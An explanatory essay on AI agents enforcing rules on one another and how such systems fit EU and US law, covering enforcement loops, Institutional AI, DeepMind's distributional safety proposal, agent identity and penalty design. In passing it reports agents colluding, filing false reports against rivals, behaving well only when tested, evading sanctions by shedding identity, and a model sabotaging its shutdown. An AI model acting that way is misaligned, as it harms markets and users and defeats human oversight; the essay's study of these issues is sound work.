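# Can AI agents that enforce rules on one another fit within existing law?

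## How AI agents can enforce rules on one another, and what the law asks

An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to pursue a goal over many steps, acting through tools, messages or payments. Agents write code, post advertisements, negotiate prices and buy from one another, often for people and companies that have never dealt with each other. Alignment is the effort to make such systems behave as the people behind them intend. Most of that work goes into individual models, which developers train on human judgements of their answers and test before release.

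Some researchers want to work on the model's surroundings as well. They propose peer enforcement, in which agents, or software acting for a group of agents, watch one another's conduct, judge whether an agent has broken a shared rule, and penalise it if so. A decentralised alignment architecture is a design that relies on such rules across a whole population of agents rather than on one central overseer.

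When people fine a trader or exclude it from a market, they need a contract or statute that allows it, and they may face a complaint afterwards. Software that fines and excludes other software affects the same traders. Whether it fits within existing law, chiefly that of the EU and the United States, depends a good deal on how these systems work and who runs them.

### Agents that pass their tests alone

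AI agents can behave less ethically in a team than alone. In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested the same model both as a single agent and as a team of agents with separate roles. The twelve tasks were two software jobs and ten consulting briefs, each brief modelled on conduct that a US federal agency had taken action against. On average, the teams did better on business goals but worse on the developer's published standards of behaviour. With Claude Opus 4.1, the single agent scored 2.92 points higher than the team on a seven-point ethics scale, and 2.27 points higher when the researchers excluded every case in which the model had refused the job.

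The models date from 2025, and Shen and colleagues do not claim that every model shows the gap, so how it arose is more useful than its size. Agents working on one narrow piece of a task overlooked the constraints on the whole. When one agent refused to take part, the other agents stopped emailing it and passed their drafts to agents that would. Simple forms of mutual review did not close the gap. This is a difficulty for peer enforcement too, because it means well-behaved agents will not necessarily correct badly behaved ones placed alongside them.

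Those teams had a common goal. *Worse Together* (2026) studies agents that serve different users, and finds that giving each user a separate agent can itself create coordination problems that matter for safety. It also cites the break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, where agents did serious harm even though they shared the goal of solving a security task. Agents with different owners may not share a goal, and may have no team leader to resolve their conflicts.

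This literature repeatedly describes two kinds of group failure, collusion and discrimination. *Institutional AI* (Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which selling agents divided a market among themselves without being told to. Each agent was following its owner's instruction to make money, and the harm came from their combined behavior. According to *Agentic Microphysics* (2026), agents that avoid deceptive coalitions when tested alone may form them in a network. *Compliant with Local Controls, Collectively Discriminatory* (2026) describes how, in regulated finance, every agent can satisfy its own controls while the group as a whole discriminates.

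The other is that agents can fail together. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) cites measurements from a system of three agents that sorted cases by urgency. Their joint error rate was about 3.5 times what it would have been if their errors were independent, and 57% of the errors came when the agents agreed. In peer enforcement, if the witnesses, the judge and the accused all run on a few related models, ten matching reports may be little better evidence than one.

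Pierucci and colleagues also argue that checking a set of rules with penalties takes less effort than testing the agents themselves. Two agents that are safe apart may be unsafe together, so a tester has to examine pairs as well as individuals. N agents make N(N−1)/2 pairs, which is 4,950 for 100 agents. They argue that the rules need checking only once, however many agents join, after which someone only has to keep track of each agent's standing.

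This approach probably saves less work than it seems to. Their checklist requires every penalty to exceed what an agent could gain by cheating, and that gain depends on who else is in the market and what they could do together. Setting the fine therefore still requires analyzing how the agents interact. The approach does keep a more modest advantage, which is that outsiders can inspect conduct and published rules far more easily than the inside of a model with billions of parameters.

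### The enforcement loop

A norm is a rule of conduct for the agents in a system, such as a ban on deceptive product claims. In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, Ye and Steinhardt (2026) use the term norm enforcement mechanism for whatever determines how violations are discovered and what penalty follows. Nearly all proposed mechanisms follow the same basic sequence: identify the agent, state the norm, observe, judge, sanction, and restore.

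Identifying an agent is harder than identifying a person, because an owner can copy an agent, delete it or restart it under a new name. A suspended agent that returns under a new name has lost nothing. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that agents' identities are transient and that dismissal and liability, which deter human employees, do not deter agents. Designers therefore tend to tie an agent's identifier to a person or company that has something to lose.

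Someone then has to state the norm in a form that agents can follow. Ye and Steinhardt wrote their norms in ordinary language in each agent's instructions, adapting real documents such as Meta's advertising policies. Next, the system has to monitor the agents, either through agents that report their peers or through a program that reads logs, prices and messages. Both methods catch only conduct that leaves a trace.

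Judging means deciding whether the evidence amounts to a violation, and the judge is often another language model. Sanctioning an agent that broke no norm is a false positive. Some false positives are honest mistakes, but Ye and Steinhardt found misaligned agents filing false reports to get rid of competitors.

The sanction may be a warning, a fine, suspension, removal, or the loss of a stake, which is money or tokens that the owner deposited in advance. In Ye and Steinhardt's simulations, an agent that lost its place earned nothing from then on. The last step, restoration, is any way for the agent to regain good standing.

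A designer can also make violations impossible instead of punishing them. *An Agent-Centric Perspective on Norm Enforcement and Sanctions* (Yan, Nardin and colleagues, 2024) calls this regimented enforcement. In regulated enforcement, an agent can break the rule and face the consequences. The paper also describes an enforcement process with five jobs. A detector notices conduct that a norm covers, an evaluator decides whether it was a breach and what should follow, and an executor applies the sanction. A controller then checks whether past sanctions worked, and a legislator revises the norms. Whoever does the last two jobs holds more power than any single evaluator, because they decide what will count as a breach in future.

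Much of this vocabulary predates language models. Computer scientists have studied rules for societies of software agents since the 1990s, in a field later called normative multi-agent systems. *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment* (2026) describes electronic institutions, the engineering side of that work. An electronic institution is a machine-readable set of roles and norms, with software that admits agents and applies sanctions.

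### Institutional AI: a published ladder of penalties

Pierucci and colleagues assume that a capable agent may have aims its developer never intended, and may behave well only while it thinks someone is testing it. On that assumption, a rule in the agent's instructions does not bind it, and the dependable way to control the agent is through what happens to it after it acts. They therefore put the rules and penalties outside the agent, where its owner, its rivals and an auditor can all read them.

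The central piece is the governance graph, a published map of the statuses an agent can have and what moves it between them. Each move has a trigger, a penalty, a duration and a waiting period before it can happen again. An agent's status also determines what it may do.

The rules are written in a fixed grammar in a public document called the manifest. Each entry specifies whom the rule covers, what conduct it requires, permits or forbids, and under what conditions it applies. The entry ends with an "or else" clause, which sets the penalty for a breach so that everybody knows it beforehand. Pierucci and colleagues treat this clause as the most important, because without it the entry is only an appeal to good behaviour, which is all that training or prompting a model can provide.

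Two programs enforce the rules. The Oracle detects violations by reading public traces such as action logs and messages, and the Controller imposes the penalty. In a companion paper with the same main title, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) built the full system for a simulated market, where it reduced collusion. One of their rules requires each firm to choose its output independently. If the Oracle finds signs of collusion in the published quantities, prices and market shares, it opens a case that cites the rule and the evidence. A policy program then selects a move that the manifest allows. The Controller checks that this move exists, that the agent has the right starting status and that any waiting period is over, then applies the penalty.

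The system keeps better records than most human disciplinary bodies do. It records every step in an append-only log, which accepts new entries but no changes or deletions. The manifest also carries a cryptographic fingerprint, so anyone can later establish which version of the rules was in force.

The simplest possible graph has two standings, Active and Suspended. Pierucci and colleagues warn that under it, a minor pricing anomaly could bring the same penalty as systematic manipulation. Their fullest example has four standings, from Active through Warning and Fined to Suspended. A fined agent keeps trading but earns less or has to place money in escrow.

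An agent's route back to Active depends on its current status. An agent under warning can join a voluntary compliance programme, a fined agent can build up credits through good conduct, and a suspended agent goes through a formal restoration procedure. In the version that Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues tested, warnings and suspensions can also expire. This added detail means somebody has to choose at least eighteen settings, including how much evidence is enough and how long a suspension lasts.

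An agent gains access to these routes by complying, which presupposes that the penalty was right. An owner who maintains that its agent did nothing wrong needs a way to reopen the verdict instead.

### Distributional AGI Safety: four layers around a market

In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) plan on a larger scale, for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to perform any task that humans routinely perform. They think AGI may first appear as a patchwork of specialised agents that trade skills with one another, so there would be no single machine for a developer to test. They propose a controlled market with four layers of protection, connected to the open internet and the ordinary financial system only through monitored gates.

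Market design is the layer closest to peer enforcement. It includes identity, reputation, incentives, tamper-proof records and "circuit breakers" that slow or halt trading when activity looks dangerous. Baseline agent safety sets entry requirements for each agent, such as resistance to manipulation and a reliable way to shut it down. Monitoring and oversight adds real-time surveillance, deliberate attacks to find weaknesses, and trained human overseers with authority to intervene. The outermost layer, regulatory mechanisms, covers liability, technical standards, insurance, limits on the concentration of power, and international coordination.

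The market layer contains most of the enforcement loop. An agent, or any agent it helps to create, may enter only after its cryptographic identifier is bound to its owner's verified legal identity. It must place a stake in escrow before taking on high-consequence tasks. If an independent AI overseer concludes that the agent acted maliciously or negligently, the stake goes to the injured party or to an insurance pool. The system can also revoke the credentials of agents that breach trust, freeze their assets and flag their entire transaction history for investigation. Lawyers argue case by case over what counts as negligence, but in this design an AI system would make that judgment and its finding would trigger the payment.

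Tomašev and colleagues expect the layers to be robust in combination, though not individually, provided they fail for largely unrelated reasons. That condition is hard to meet when AI systems run several of the layers. The figures on joint errors above are a reason to check whether it holds before relying on the combination.

The two designs differ on secrecy. Pierucci and colleagues want agents to know every possible penalty in advance, because an agent can only respond to penalties it knows about. Tomašev and colleagues expect advanced agents to operate just below any threshold they can see, so they want the exact triggers for intervention to stay hidden and change over time, as in a financial audit. Both arguments have merit, but a firm accused of letting its agent cross a secret threshold will find it hard to show that the agent did not.

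Tomašev and colleagues concede that their framework needs some centralised enforcement infrastructure. Whoever gained control of it, whether powerful human interests or the collective of agents itself, could disable the safeguards, bypass them or use them as a weapon. They describe this as a tension between a decentralised market and the need for central oversight. They call for ways to keep "the governors" accountable but don't specify any.

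### Who can change the rules or stop the system

That concession matters because legal rules have to be directed at someone. The operator of an enforcement system is whoever runs it and could change or stop it. Control takes one of three forms, depending on who the operator is.

A single company can run the enforcement, even if the agents belong to hundreds of others. A consortium of companies can also run it jointly, and some of them may compete with each other or with the firms whose agents they police. With no operator, the rules run as smart contracts, which are programs that execute automatically when their conditions are met. These programs run on a blockchain, a shared ledger that many independent computers maintain, and nobody has kept the power to alter or halt them.

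Enforcement systems with no operator at all are hard to find. *ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025), a draft standard for the Ethereum blockchain, is one building block for them. It provides public registries of agents' identities, reputations and checks on their work, for use between organisations that have no reason to trust each other. Nobody can delete the pointers that the registries place on the blockchain. But the draft leaves penalties to separate validation protocols and allows the validator to be a single trusted agent, so a system can combine a registry that has no operator with a validator that has one.

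Ruan and Zhang (2026), in *AgentCity*, object that earlier governance systems all assume one organisation owns every agent. In their design, agents with different owners vote on working rules, which then run as smart contracts on a public blockchain, but humans write the foundational contracts, which the agents cannot alter. Four kinds of built-in "clerk" agent handle registration, debate, inspection and drafting, and Ruan and Zhang assume for now that the clerks are trustworthy. A human Override Panel of at least five members can freeze operations, amend the constitution and order sanctions. Judged by who could change or stop it, AgentCity looks much more like a consortium than a system without an operator.

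The pattern is common. Ye and Steinhardt leave reporting to peers but assume that a single verifier, in practice one language model, decides what counts as a violation. Institutional AI needs someone to write its manifest and run its Oracle. The market that Tomašev and colleagues propose has a central directory. In these papers, "decentralised" usually refers to who owns the agents or who reports on them, and much less to who decides.

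### A suspended seller among 100 agents

Suppose 100 selling agents, belonging to different firms, trade in one online market whose norms forbid misleading product claims. Several rivals' agents report a small firm's agent, though nobody at the rival firms told them to. An AI judge reads the reports and the agent's recent listings and finds a violation. The system then moves the agent from Active to Suspended and freezes its stake. The small firm finds out when the orders stop, and insists that its listings were accurate.

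The system records a penalty against the agent, but the firm loses the sales and cannot use its deposit. In Ruan and Zhang's design, sanctions are meant to reach the human owner, because the owner has legal standing and the agent does not. The owner is a legal person, which means the law treats it as able to hold rights and duties, own property, sue and be sued. Both human beings and companies are legal persons. *Positive Alignment* (2026) contrasts two ways to make agents accountable. One holds owners or developers strictly liable for what their agents do, and the other would give the agents a form of personhood and perhaps resources of their own.

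The suspension raises three questions. The first is about attribution, which means treating an agent's act in law as the act of a particular person or company. The reports might count as statements by the rival firms, although no employee wrote or read them. The suspension might be the act of the market's operator, or of every member of a consortium. If there is no operator, it is hard to say whose act it is. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) observes that no technical legal infrastructure yet attributes agents' acts and allocates liability across organisations in real time. It also leaves open the legal position when an agent acts in a way that neither its principal nor its deployer could foresee.

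Another question is who is accountable for the agents' acts. *Designing for Accountable Agents* (Cranefield and Oren, 2026) cites a review of 217 articles on non-governmental organisations that found 113 different conceptions of accountability. It identifies a common core in which one party must explain its conduct to another, which can question it and impose consequences. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends that a responsible party be identifiable and answerable for each agent. This is sensible but would not help the small firm much, because its loss came from several reports, a verdict and a rule. A different party may be responsible for each, and every one of them can say that its own contribution would have done no harm alone.

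The remaining question is contestability, or the firm's ability to challenge the result and have it corrected. In the account that Cranefield and Oren draw on, accountability has three phases: the party under scrutiny gives information, the two sides debate it, and a judgement or sanction follows. An automated loop can go from information to sanction in seconds, without the debate. How easily the firm can force a debate depends on the form of control. If there is a single operator, the firm has somewhere to send a complaint and very likely has a contract with the operator. In a consortium, the people who hear the complaint may work for the rivals whose agents filed the reports. If the market has no operator, there may be nobody with the power to lift the suspension, even if the firm has a complete and unalterable record of it.

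## Whom the law sees when an agent acts

In the EU and the United States, an AI agent is not a legal person. It cannot own the deposit that a market freezes, be a party to the contract that allows the freeze, or sue to get the money back. The law attributes its acts to a person or company, or to nobody.

This causes little trouble for ordinary purchases. It causes more when one program accuses another and a third judges the accusation, and more still when nobody can tell whether an agent joining the market is one that the market previously suspended.

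### Contracts that programs make

The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act is a 1999 model statute that nearly every US state has adopted. The Massachusetts General Court's *Section 14*, whose wording is typical, allows two parties' electronic agents to form a contract even if no individual knew what the agents did or reviewed the terms. According to the drafters' official comment, an electronic agent is a tool, and whoever uses a tool is generally responsible for its results. The intention that a contract requires comes from how people program and use the machine.

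The drafters were thinking of a bookseller's website and a carmaker's system for ordering parts. They also foresaw programs that would learn from experience and act autonomously, and left the courts to adapt the definition to them. The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 has a similar rule, but it applies only if the agent's action is legally attributable to the person the contract would bind.

In 2024 UNCITRAL, the United Nations body for trade law, adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting, which has force only in countries that enact it. Under the Model Law, the parties can agree on how to attribute an automated system's actions. If they have not agreed, an action is attributed to whoever uses the system to take such actions. The other party cannot rely on an action if the user could not reasonably have expected it and the other party knew, or should have known, that the user did not expect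 it.

In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), Singapore's Court of Appeal ruled on unexpected trades made by an algorithm. B2C2 used the algorithm to trade on Quoine's cryptocurrency exchange. After a fault in Quoine's systems, the algorithm sold ether at about 250 times the market price, and Quoine reversed the trades the next day. Quoine argued that the trades rested on a mistake. That defence depends on what the other side knew, and no human at B2C2 had known of the trades as they happened. The majority therefore looked at what the programmer had known and intended. It found nothing that made the trades void and held Quoine to its own terms, which made completed trades irreversible. One judge dissented, reasoning that any reasonable trader who saw those prices would have recognised a mistake at once.

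The majority could reason this way because B2C2's program was deterministic. The same inputs always produced the same output, so the programmer's choices determined what it would do. That is much less true of an agent built on a language model.

These rules concern making and performing contracts. In the market of 100 selling agents, they bind the small firm to the market's terms because its agent accepted them. They help much less with the accusation, because a rival's report is neither an offer nor an acceptance, the rival and the small firm may have no contract with each other, and the Uniform Act does not cover unilateral acts. A court could still reason that the agent is the rival's tool and treat the report as the rival's own statement. But liability for a false accusation often depends on what the accuser knew, and no human at the rival firm knew there was a report. Looking back to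 the programmer does not help if nobody wrote an instruction about when to accuse a competitor.

UNCITRAL's test of who uses the system suggests that the AI judge's verdict is attributable to the company that runs the market, or to every member of a consortium if one runs it. If there is no operator, the only users may be the traders who submitted to the AI judge, including the one it suspended.

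### Thin and thick identity

Attribution also requires knowing which agent acted. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, imagine a household that asks an AI assistant to speed up its internet connection. The assistant starts seventeen copies of itself, which consult another company's model and launch a group of small open-source agents. Three months later, the FBI visits the household because something in the chain had been using a defence contractor's network. The small agents no longer exist, and nobody recognises the agent named in the logs.

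An investigator might want to establish two kinds of identity. Thin identity links an agent's act to a human or a company, much as a bank has to know who is behind an account. Thick identity distinguishes one agent from another as a lasting unit with reasonably coherent goals. A court needs thin identity to make an owner pay, while thick identity matters if the penalty is meant to change the agent's own behavior.

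Arbel and colleagues think the law will need to reach both AI agents and their owners. They compare an AI agent to a Wal-Mart employee who goes on a killing spree. It would be perverse if the law could reach only Wal-Mart, which often could not have foreseen the attack, and never the employee. Owners of AI agents often can't foresee harm either, because they delegate work so that they don't have to watch every decision.

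But the penalty is useful only if it hits the right agent. Suppose Anna and Betty are identical twins, and Anna always gets the blame. If Betty does not care about Anna, she can do as she likes. It is worse if both are content as long as either of them prospers, because Anna will happily confess to what Betty did and give Betty her money before a court can take it. An enforcer therefore has to treat the twins as a single agent if they are devoted to each other, and as two agents if they are indifferent.

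An enforcer rarely knows which kind of software agent it is dealing with. Copies of one model may share goals or compete, and agents built on different companies' models may work as a unit. Some agents exist for only minutes, while others gradually change their model, instructions and memory until nothing original is left. Nobody can yet determine an agent's goals by examining the numbers inside its model, so observers have to infer them from its conduct, even though two agents can behave alike for different reasons.

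There is a little evidence about how models treat their own copies. Arbel and colleagues cite 2025 tests by Palisade Research, in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial runs. When the researchers told models that the machine held their only copy, the ones that already resisted shutdown resisted more. Arbel and colleagues take this to suggest that some models extend their concern to copies. The finding is weak support for a system of penalties, because the effect was fairly small, it came from a change of wording in a prompt, and those models are now old.

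Peer enforcement mostly takes thick identity for granted, since a suspension deters an agent only if it cannot come back under another name.

### Credentials that an agent cannot sell or drop

*Distributed Legal Infrastructure for a Trustworthy Agentic Web* (Chaffer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls this kind of evasion identity shedding. The agent drops the reputation, debts and sanctions attached to its old name but keeps its money and everything it has learned. Transferable identities make this easier. Under ERC-8004, the draft Ethereum standard for agent registries, an agent's identity is a token that its owner can transfer to someone else.

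Chaffer and colleagues instead propose "soulbound" credentials, which are tokens that the holder cannot transfer. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) describes the registration system these credentials would need. Combined, the two proposals work roughly as follows.

A registrar checks who operates the agent, using government documents and perhaps biometrics. It records a cryptographic fingerprint of the agent's code, may take a stake, and issues a token to the agent's address on the ledger. The token's software has no function for moving it to another address. Before a deal, the agent signs a message with the private key for its address, and the other side checks the signature, the token and a register of sanctions. If a market suspends the agent, the suspension goes on the token's record, and every market that consults the register can turn the agent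 away. The companies that supply the underlying models could also refuse to serve the agent, which would leave it unable to run.

If the owner copies the suspended agent and starts the copy at a new address, the copy has all the old abilities but no token. It therefore has to register, and the registrar asks who made it and what it inherited. Leibo and colleagues say an agent might count as new if it starts from default settings, with its own keys and nothing carried over. They also suggest barring a sanctioned operator from creating new agents, or letting the new ones start only on probation.

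This scheme depends more on the registrar than on the token. A soulbound token cannot leave its address, but the owner can give the private key to somebody else, and whoever has the key controls the token. The fingerprint identifies one version of the code, so it changes with every update. The owner can still copy the model and register the copy through a relative or a new company. Where registrars are careful and markets check the register, the scheme gives good thin identity but only rough thick identity. Leibo and colleagues also worry about credentials that certify their holder as human, because poor people might sell theirs to AI agents, which could use them to escape a sanction.

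### No personhood

Legal scholars and legislators disagree about what status an AI agent should have. When agents enforce rules on one another, the practical test of each position is whether a penalty on an agent would affect anyone who has assets to lose or a reason to care.

In the US, Idaho in 2022 and Utah in 2024 passed laws that deny legal personhood to AI, animals and parts of the natural environment. A more detailed Ohio bill from 2025 would bar AI systems from owning property or serving as a company's director or manager, and would make a system's owner or user responsible for the harm it caused.

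In 2017 the European Parliament asked the Commission to consider, as a long-term option, making the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons" responsible for the damage they cause. More than 150 experts in robotics, law and ethics signed an open letter against the idea in 2018. In 2019 an expert group advising the Commission concluded that liability law did not need the new status, because people and existing legal entities could bear the responsibility. Victims could collect from an electronic person only if somebody had funded it, and the amount of funding would in effect cap their compensation. By 2020 Parliament was proposing liability rules that treated AI systems as having no legal personality, and the EU has never created the status.

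The expert group's point about money applies to peer enforcement. When an agent's owner is known and solvent, a penalty requires no new kind of legal person, because the owner already bears it. The state bans also do not stop a private market from suspending agents or keeping records on them, because suspending an agent under a contract does not make it a legal person.

Problems arise when an agent's owner can't be found. Leibo and colleagues consider requiring every agent to have a responsible human or company on record, but think this won't be enough, because owners die or hide behind anonymous companies. An agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers could keep running for years after its owner's death. Its funds would probably belong in law to the owner's heirs, who may not know the agent exists. In that case, a fine would take their money without their knowledge, and would deter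 nobody unless the agent itself responds to penalties.

### Duties without rights

O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Law-Following AI*, worry about AI agents that can do by computer what would be illegal for a human. They propose designing agents that refuse to break the law even when their owners want them to. But O'Keefe (2025), in *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?*, points out that the law places duties on persons, so an AI agent currently has no more legal duty than a cow does.

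One way around this is the fiction that an agent "breaks the law" whenever a human who did the same thing would have broken it. O'Keefe prefers to make agents "legal actors" with real duties but no rights. Agents may soon do things that no human could, such as deal with hundreds of people at once or erase their own memories, and a jury would struggle to imagine a human doing the same. A law written only for AI would also have no human version to compare with. Real duties matter for liability too, because employers answer for an employee's conduct only if the employee committed a legal wrong, and an agent without duties cannot commit one.

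The fiction may be enough for peer enforcement. A market's terms can forbid agents from doing anything that would be illegal for a human, and the rule binds agents because their owners agreed to those terms. An AI judge that found an agent guilty of price-fixing would then be applying a contract rather than the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, whatever it called the offence.

Imposing real duties on an AI agent would not by itself give an enforcer anything to collect, because an agent without rights owns nothing. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (Hernandez Delgado, 2025) points to bodies that can already be held liable without legal personhood. In Spain, entities such as investment funds and communities of flat-owners have their own tax numbers and assets, and they can be sued and fined. British authorised unit trusts, also a kind of investment fund, are similar. An AI agent could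 likewise have a separate fund, perhaps an escrowed computing budget, to pay its fines, and a licence that a regulator could withdraw.

This deals with the assets, but in a fund it is humans who have a reason to care about a penalty. Investors lose money when the fund pays a fine, and managers may lose their authorisation. Claims against a unit trust also go through its manager or trustee. With an AI agent, the person who cares would be whoever put up the money, so the penalty would again fall on the owner.

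Hernandez Delgado is sceptical about the agents themselves, citing experiments in which capable models behaved well under evaluation without internalising the goal. The paper calls this "performative compliance". Such an agent would respect its duties only while its peers were monitoring it.

### A company that AI agents run

Arbel and colleagues propose one legal form to address both identity problems, the "algorithmic corporation" or A-corp. Identified humans would own it and AI agents would run it. Like an ordinary company, it could hold property, make contracts, sue and be sued. Existing company law does not quite allow AI agents to run a company. Delaware, for example, requires directors to be human. But Wyoming and Tennessee already recognise organisations partly governed by software, and Arbel and colleagues regard the A-corp as a modest further step. They would not use a blockchain,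 because its usual attractions are anonymity and independence from government, and an A-corp needs the opposite.

The owner gives a cryptographic master key to an AI manager, which can issue limited tokens to other agents, such as one that only allows reading network settings or one that allows spending up to $100. A public register lets a bank or market check in a fraction of a second whether a token covers a transaction. Anything an agent signs with a valid token is the A-corp's act, and the A-corp cannot plead that a subordinate exceeded its role. In a peer-enforcement market, a report signed this way would be the A-corp's, however many copies helped write it.

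Thick identity is supposed to follow from an A-corp's property. Every agent needs money and computing power, whatever its goals. A manager that shares the master key with an agent with different goals may lose both, so it will give wide powers only to agents whose goals match its own. A-corps that choose badly run out of money and disappear. The survivors should behave like coherent agents, without anyone having to count the programs inside them.

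A fine would then reach real assets, and the agents in charge would have a reason to avoid it. Arbel and colleagues stress that deterrence doesn't require an agent to feel fear or pain, only to adjust its conduct when its goals are at risk. But it does require lasting goals. An agent with one afternoon's work to finish loses little from a fine next month, unless the manager above it plans further ahead.

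Weeding out bad A-corps by letting them fail can also leave their victims without full compensation. Arbel and colleagues favour limited liability, so owners would ordinarily lose only what they had put in, and victims could recover only what the A-corp's assets covered. Courts could still "pierce the corporate veil", making owners pay personally, if an A-corp had too little capital or served as a cover for fraud. Arbel and colleagues are open to more owner liability if experience shows a need for it.

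### Personhood as a bundle of duties

Leibo and colleagues treat personhood as a bundle of rights and duties that societies assign for practical reasons and can separate. They do not think there is a fact about what a person really is. An agent might be able to make contracts and face penalties without having a vote, and without anyone deciding whether it is conscious. New Zealand made the Whanganui River a legal person in 2017 without having to claim that it thinks.

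They base their approach to agents that cause harm on maritime law. When a ship's owner is abroad or hidden behind other companies, a claimant can proceed against the ship itself, and a court can arrest and sell it. For agents with a known owner, the model is the Roman *peculium*, a fund that a slave-owner let a slave trade with, which also capped the owner's liability. An AI agent would similarly have registered capital or insurance. An agent without an owner would still need a registered title to operate, which a court could seize.

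Arresting a program is less effective than arresting a ship. A ship is valuable and unique, so an owner who wants it back has to come to court, but arresting a program leaves every other copy running. The registered title is a better substitute for the ship, because it is deliberately kept scarce and an agent that needs registered trading partners cannot do without it. It is uncertain whether an ownerless agent would behave better to keep its title, but taking the title away would still shut a faulty agent out of the market, which Leibo and colleagues count as a purpose of sanctions in its own right.

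They also sketch a "relational" version, in which an agent's identity consists of its place among supervisors and peers. If the agent does harm, its supervisor might lose capacity, and peers that should have monitored it might go on probation. This gives more parties a reason to care about the harm. But it is risky for peer enforcement, because agents that share the penalty have a motive to conceal one another's violations, or to report every doubtful case to protect themselves.

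### Shell companies

An owner can avoid most of this with an old trick, which is to put each agent in its own company with very little money, let the market fine the company until its money runs out, and then start another. Leibo and colleagues compare cloned agents to "phoenix companies", which people set up to escape the debts of a previous company.

The worry is greater if the company has no humans in it. According to a commentary in Technical.ly, US courts apply the law of the state of incorporation to a company's internal affairs. If one state allowed AI systems to run limited liability companies without human members, such a company could therefore operate nationwide. The legal scholar Lynn LoPucki argued in 2018 that businesses run by algorithms should be banned because they would mostly be useful for crime.

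Arbel and colleagues reply that an A-corp would have to disclose its human owners, and that registering and funding each new one costs money. They want courts to be quick to pierce the corporate veil, and they would eventually require agents that deal with the public to act through an A-corp. If owners moved to lax jurisdictions, regulators could impose conditions on access to US markets and computing power. The disclosure rule would be a considerable change, because since March 2025 the US Treasury has exempted companies formed in the United States from reporting who ultimately owns them.

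The objection also counts against bans on AI personhood. Under a law like Utah's, a human can still form an ordinary company, let software make its decisions and lose only what is in the company. Denying the agent personhood does not increase the company's assets.

A market operator can protect itself more simply by demanding a deposit so large that it matters much less who is behind the company. Big firms can afford such a deposit more easily than the small seller in the example. The deposit also protects only the people whom the market's rules allow to claim on it. A customer without that right can sue only the company, and if the company has no assets, recovery depends on whether a court will hold the people behind it liable.

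## Where the power to make rules and impose penalties comes from

A state can fine a trader because a statute gives it the power, but a private market usually has no such statute and relies on consent. An agent's owner accepts the market's terms when the agent enters, and those terms contain both the norms and the penalties. The market needs that consent to keep a deposit as a penalty, because the money belongs to someone else.

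### Accepting rules by entering

In *Cavendish Square Holding BV v Talal El Makdessi* (2015), the UK Supreme Court held that a driver, Mr Beavis, had accepted the terms on the signs at an English retail park by driving in. About twenty signs stated a two-hour limit and an £85 charge for breaking it, and cameras read the number plates. Mr Beavis left his car there for nearly three hours in April 2013 and refused to pay. The court decided his appeal together with a larger commercial dispute.

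An agent market can work the same way, with a file instead of the signs. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues call their manifest a "public contract", and their system publishes it before any agent makes a decision. If an agent accepts the terms, the rules on electronic contracting bind its owner to them.

English judges do not generally review whether a bargain is fair, unless fraud, duress or undue influence undermined the consent, but they control what one side can take from the other when the other breaks it. A market is therefore largely free to choose its norms but has much less freedom to choose its penalties.

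Some measures don't need the owner's consent. A trader can usually refuse to deal with an agent it distrusts, and a market can refuse to admit one, though competition law may apply if competitors arrange the exclusion together. But keeping a deposit or imposing a debt requires the owner's agreement or a statute. Most cases where consent is doubtful therefore depend on whether the measure only excludes the agent or imposes a financial penalty on its owner.

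### Norms without an author, votes and outsiders

Norms can emerge from agents' repeated dealings without anyone designing them. For example, the 100 selling agents might gradually stop trading with any agent that is slow to answer price queries, perhaps without any human knowing.

Contract law can recognize unwritten rules. Under the Uniform Commercial Code, the model statute behind most US sales law, a practice can become part of a contract if traders follow it so regularly that each side can expect it of the other. It binds those who know of it or should know. A habit that formed among programs last week would rarely qualify. Agents could still respond to a breach by trading with someone else, but a system that fined an agent for breaking the habit would have no contract term to rely on. To impose fines, the market would have to write the norm into its rules, tell the agents' owners, and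 apply it only from then on.

In AgentCity, Ruan and Zhang's design, agents vote on the working rules. An owner whose agent voted for a rule has a weak complaint about it, but one whose agent voted against it is bound only if the entry terms allowed a majority to change the rules. The amendment clause in those terms therefore matters more than the vote. It should specify which subjects a vote can cover, how much notice owners get, and whether they can leave with their deposits before a change takes effect. Otherwise, a majority could double the fines while the dissenters' deposits were locked in. The clause must also say who gets a vote, since an owner running 51 of the 100 agents would otherwise win every time.

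Neither the market nor its sellers can fine outsiders under rules they never accepted. If a buyer's agent that never registered floods the sellers with fake orders, the market can shut it out, and the sellers can sue its owner if the conduct was unlawful. Displaying the manifest publicly may not bind the owner in the way the signs in the car park bound the driver. Those signs were large and legible, and a driver had a fair opportunity to read them, whereas an agent that arrives at a single listing through a search engine may never come across the manifest. Requiring agents to register before they can do anything the norms cover would be safer.

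### How large a penalty has to be

Pierucci and colleagues model a sanction as an amount S subtracted from the value u that an agent gets from an action, leaving the agent with u − S. Let Δu be the extra amount an agent could earn by breaking the norm while everyone else complies. If S is larger than the largest Δu open to any agent, compliance is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no agent can do better by changing its behavior while the others keep theirs the same.

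Suppose a misleading product claim earns a seller 100. If the system catches every violation, a sanction of 101 turns that gain into a loss of 1. To allow for missed violations, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues require p × S to be at least as large as the gain, where p is the probability that a violation leads to a sanction. S is the total cost of being caught, including any fine and the earnings an agent loses during a suspension. If the market catches half of all violations, a sanction of 200 only cancels the gain on average, so it must exceed 200 for cheating to lose money. If the market catches one in ten, the sanction must exceed 1,000.

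False positives raise the sanction needed to deter violations. If honest agents also face a probability q of a sanction, complying lowers the risk only from p to q, so the condition becomes (p − q) × S ≥ gain. With p at 50% and q at 10%, the sanction in the example rises from 200 to 250.

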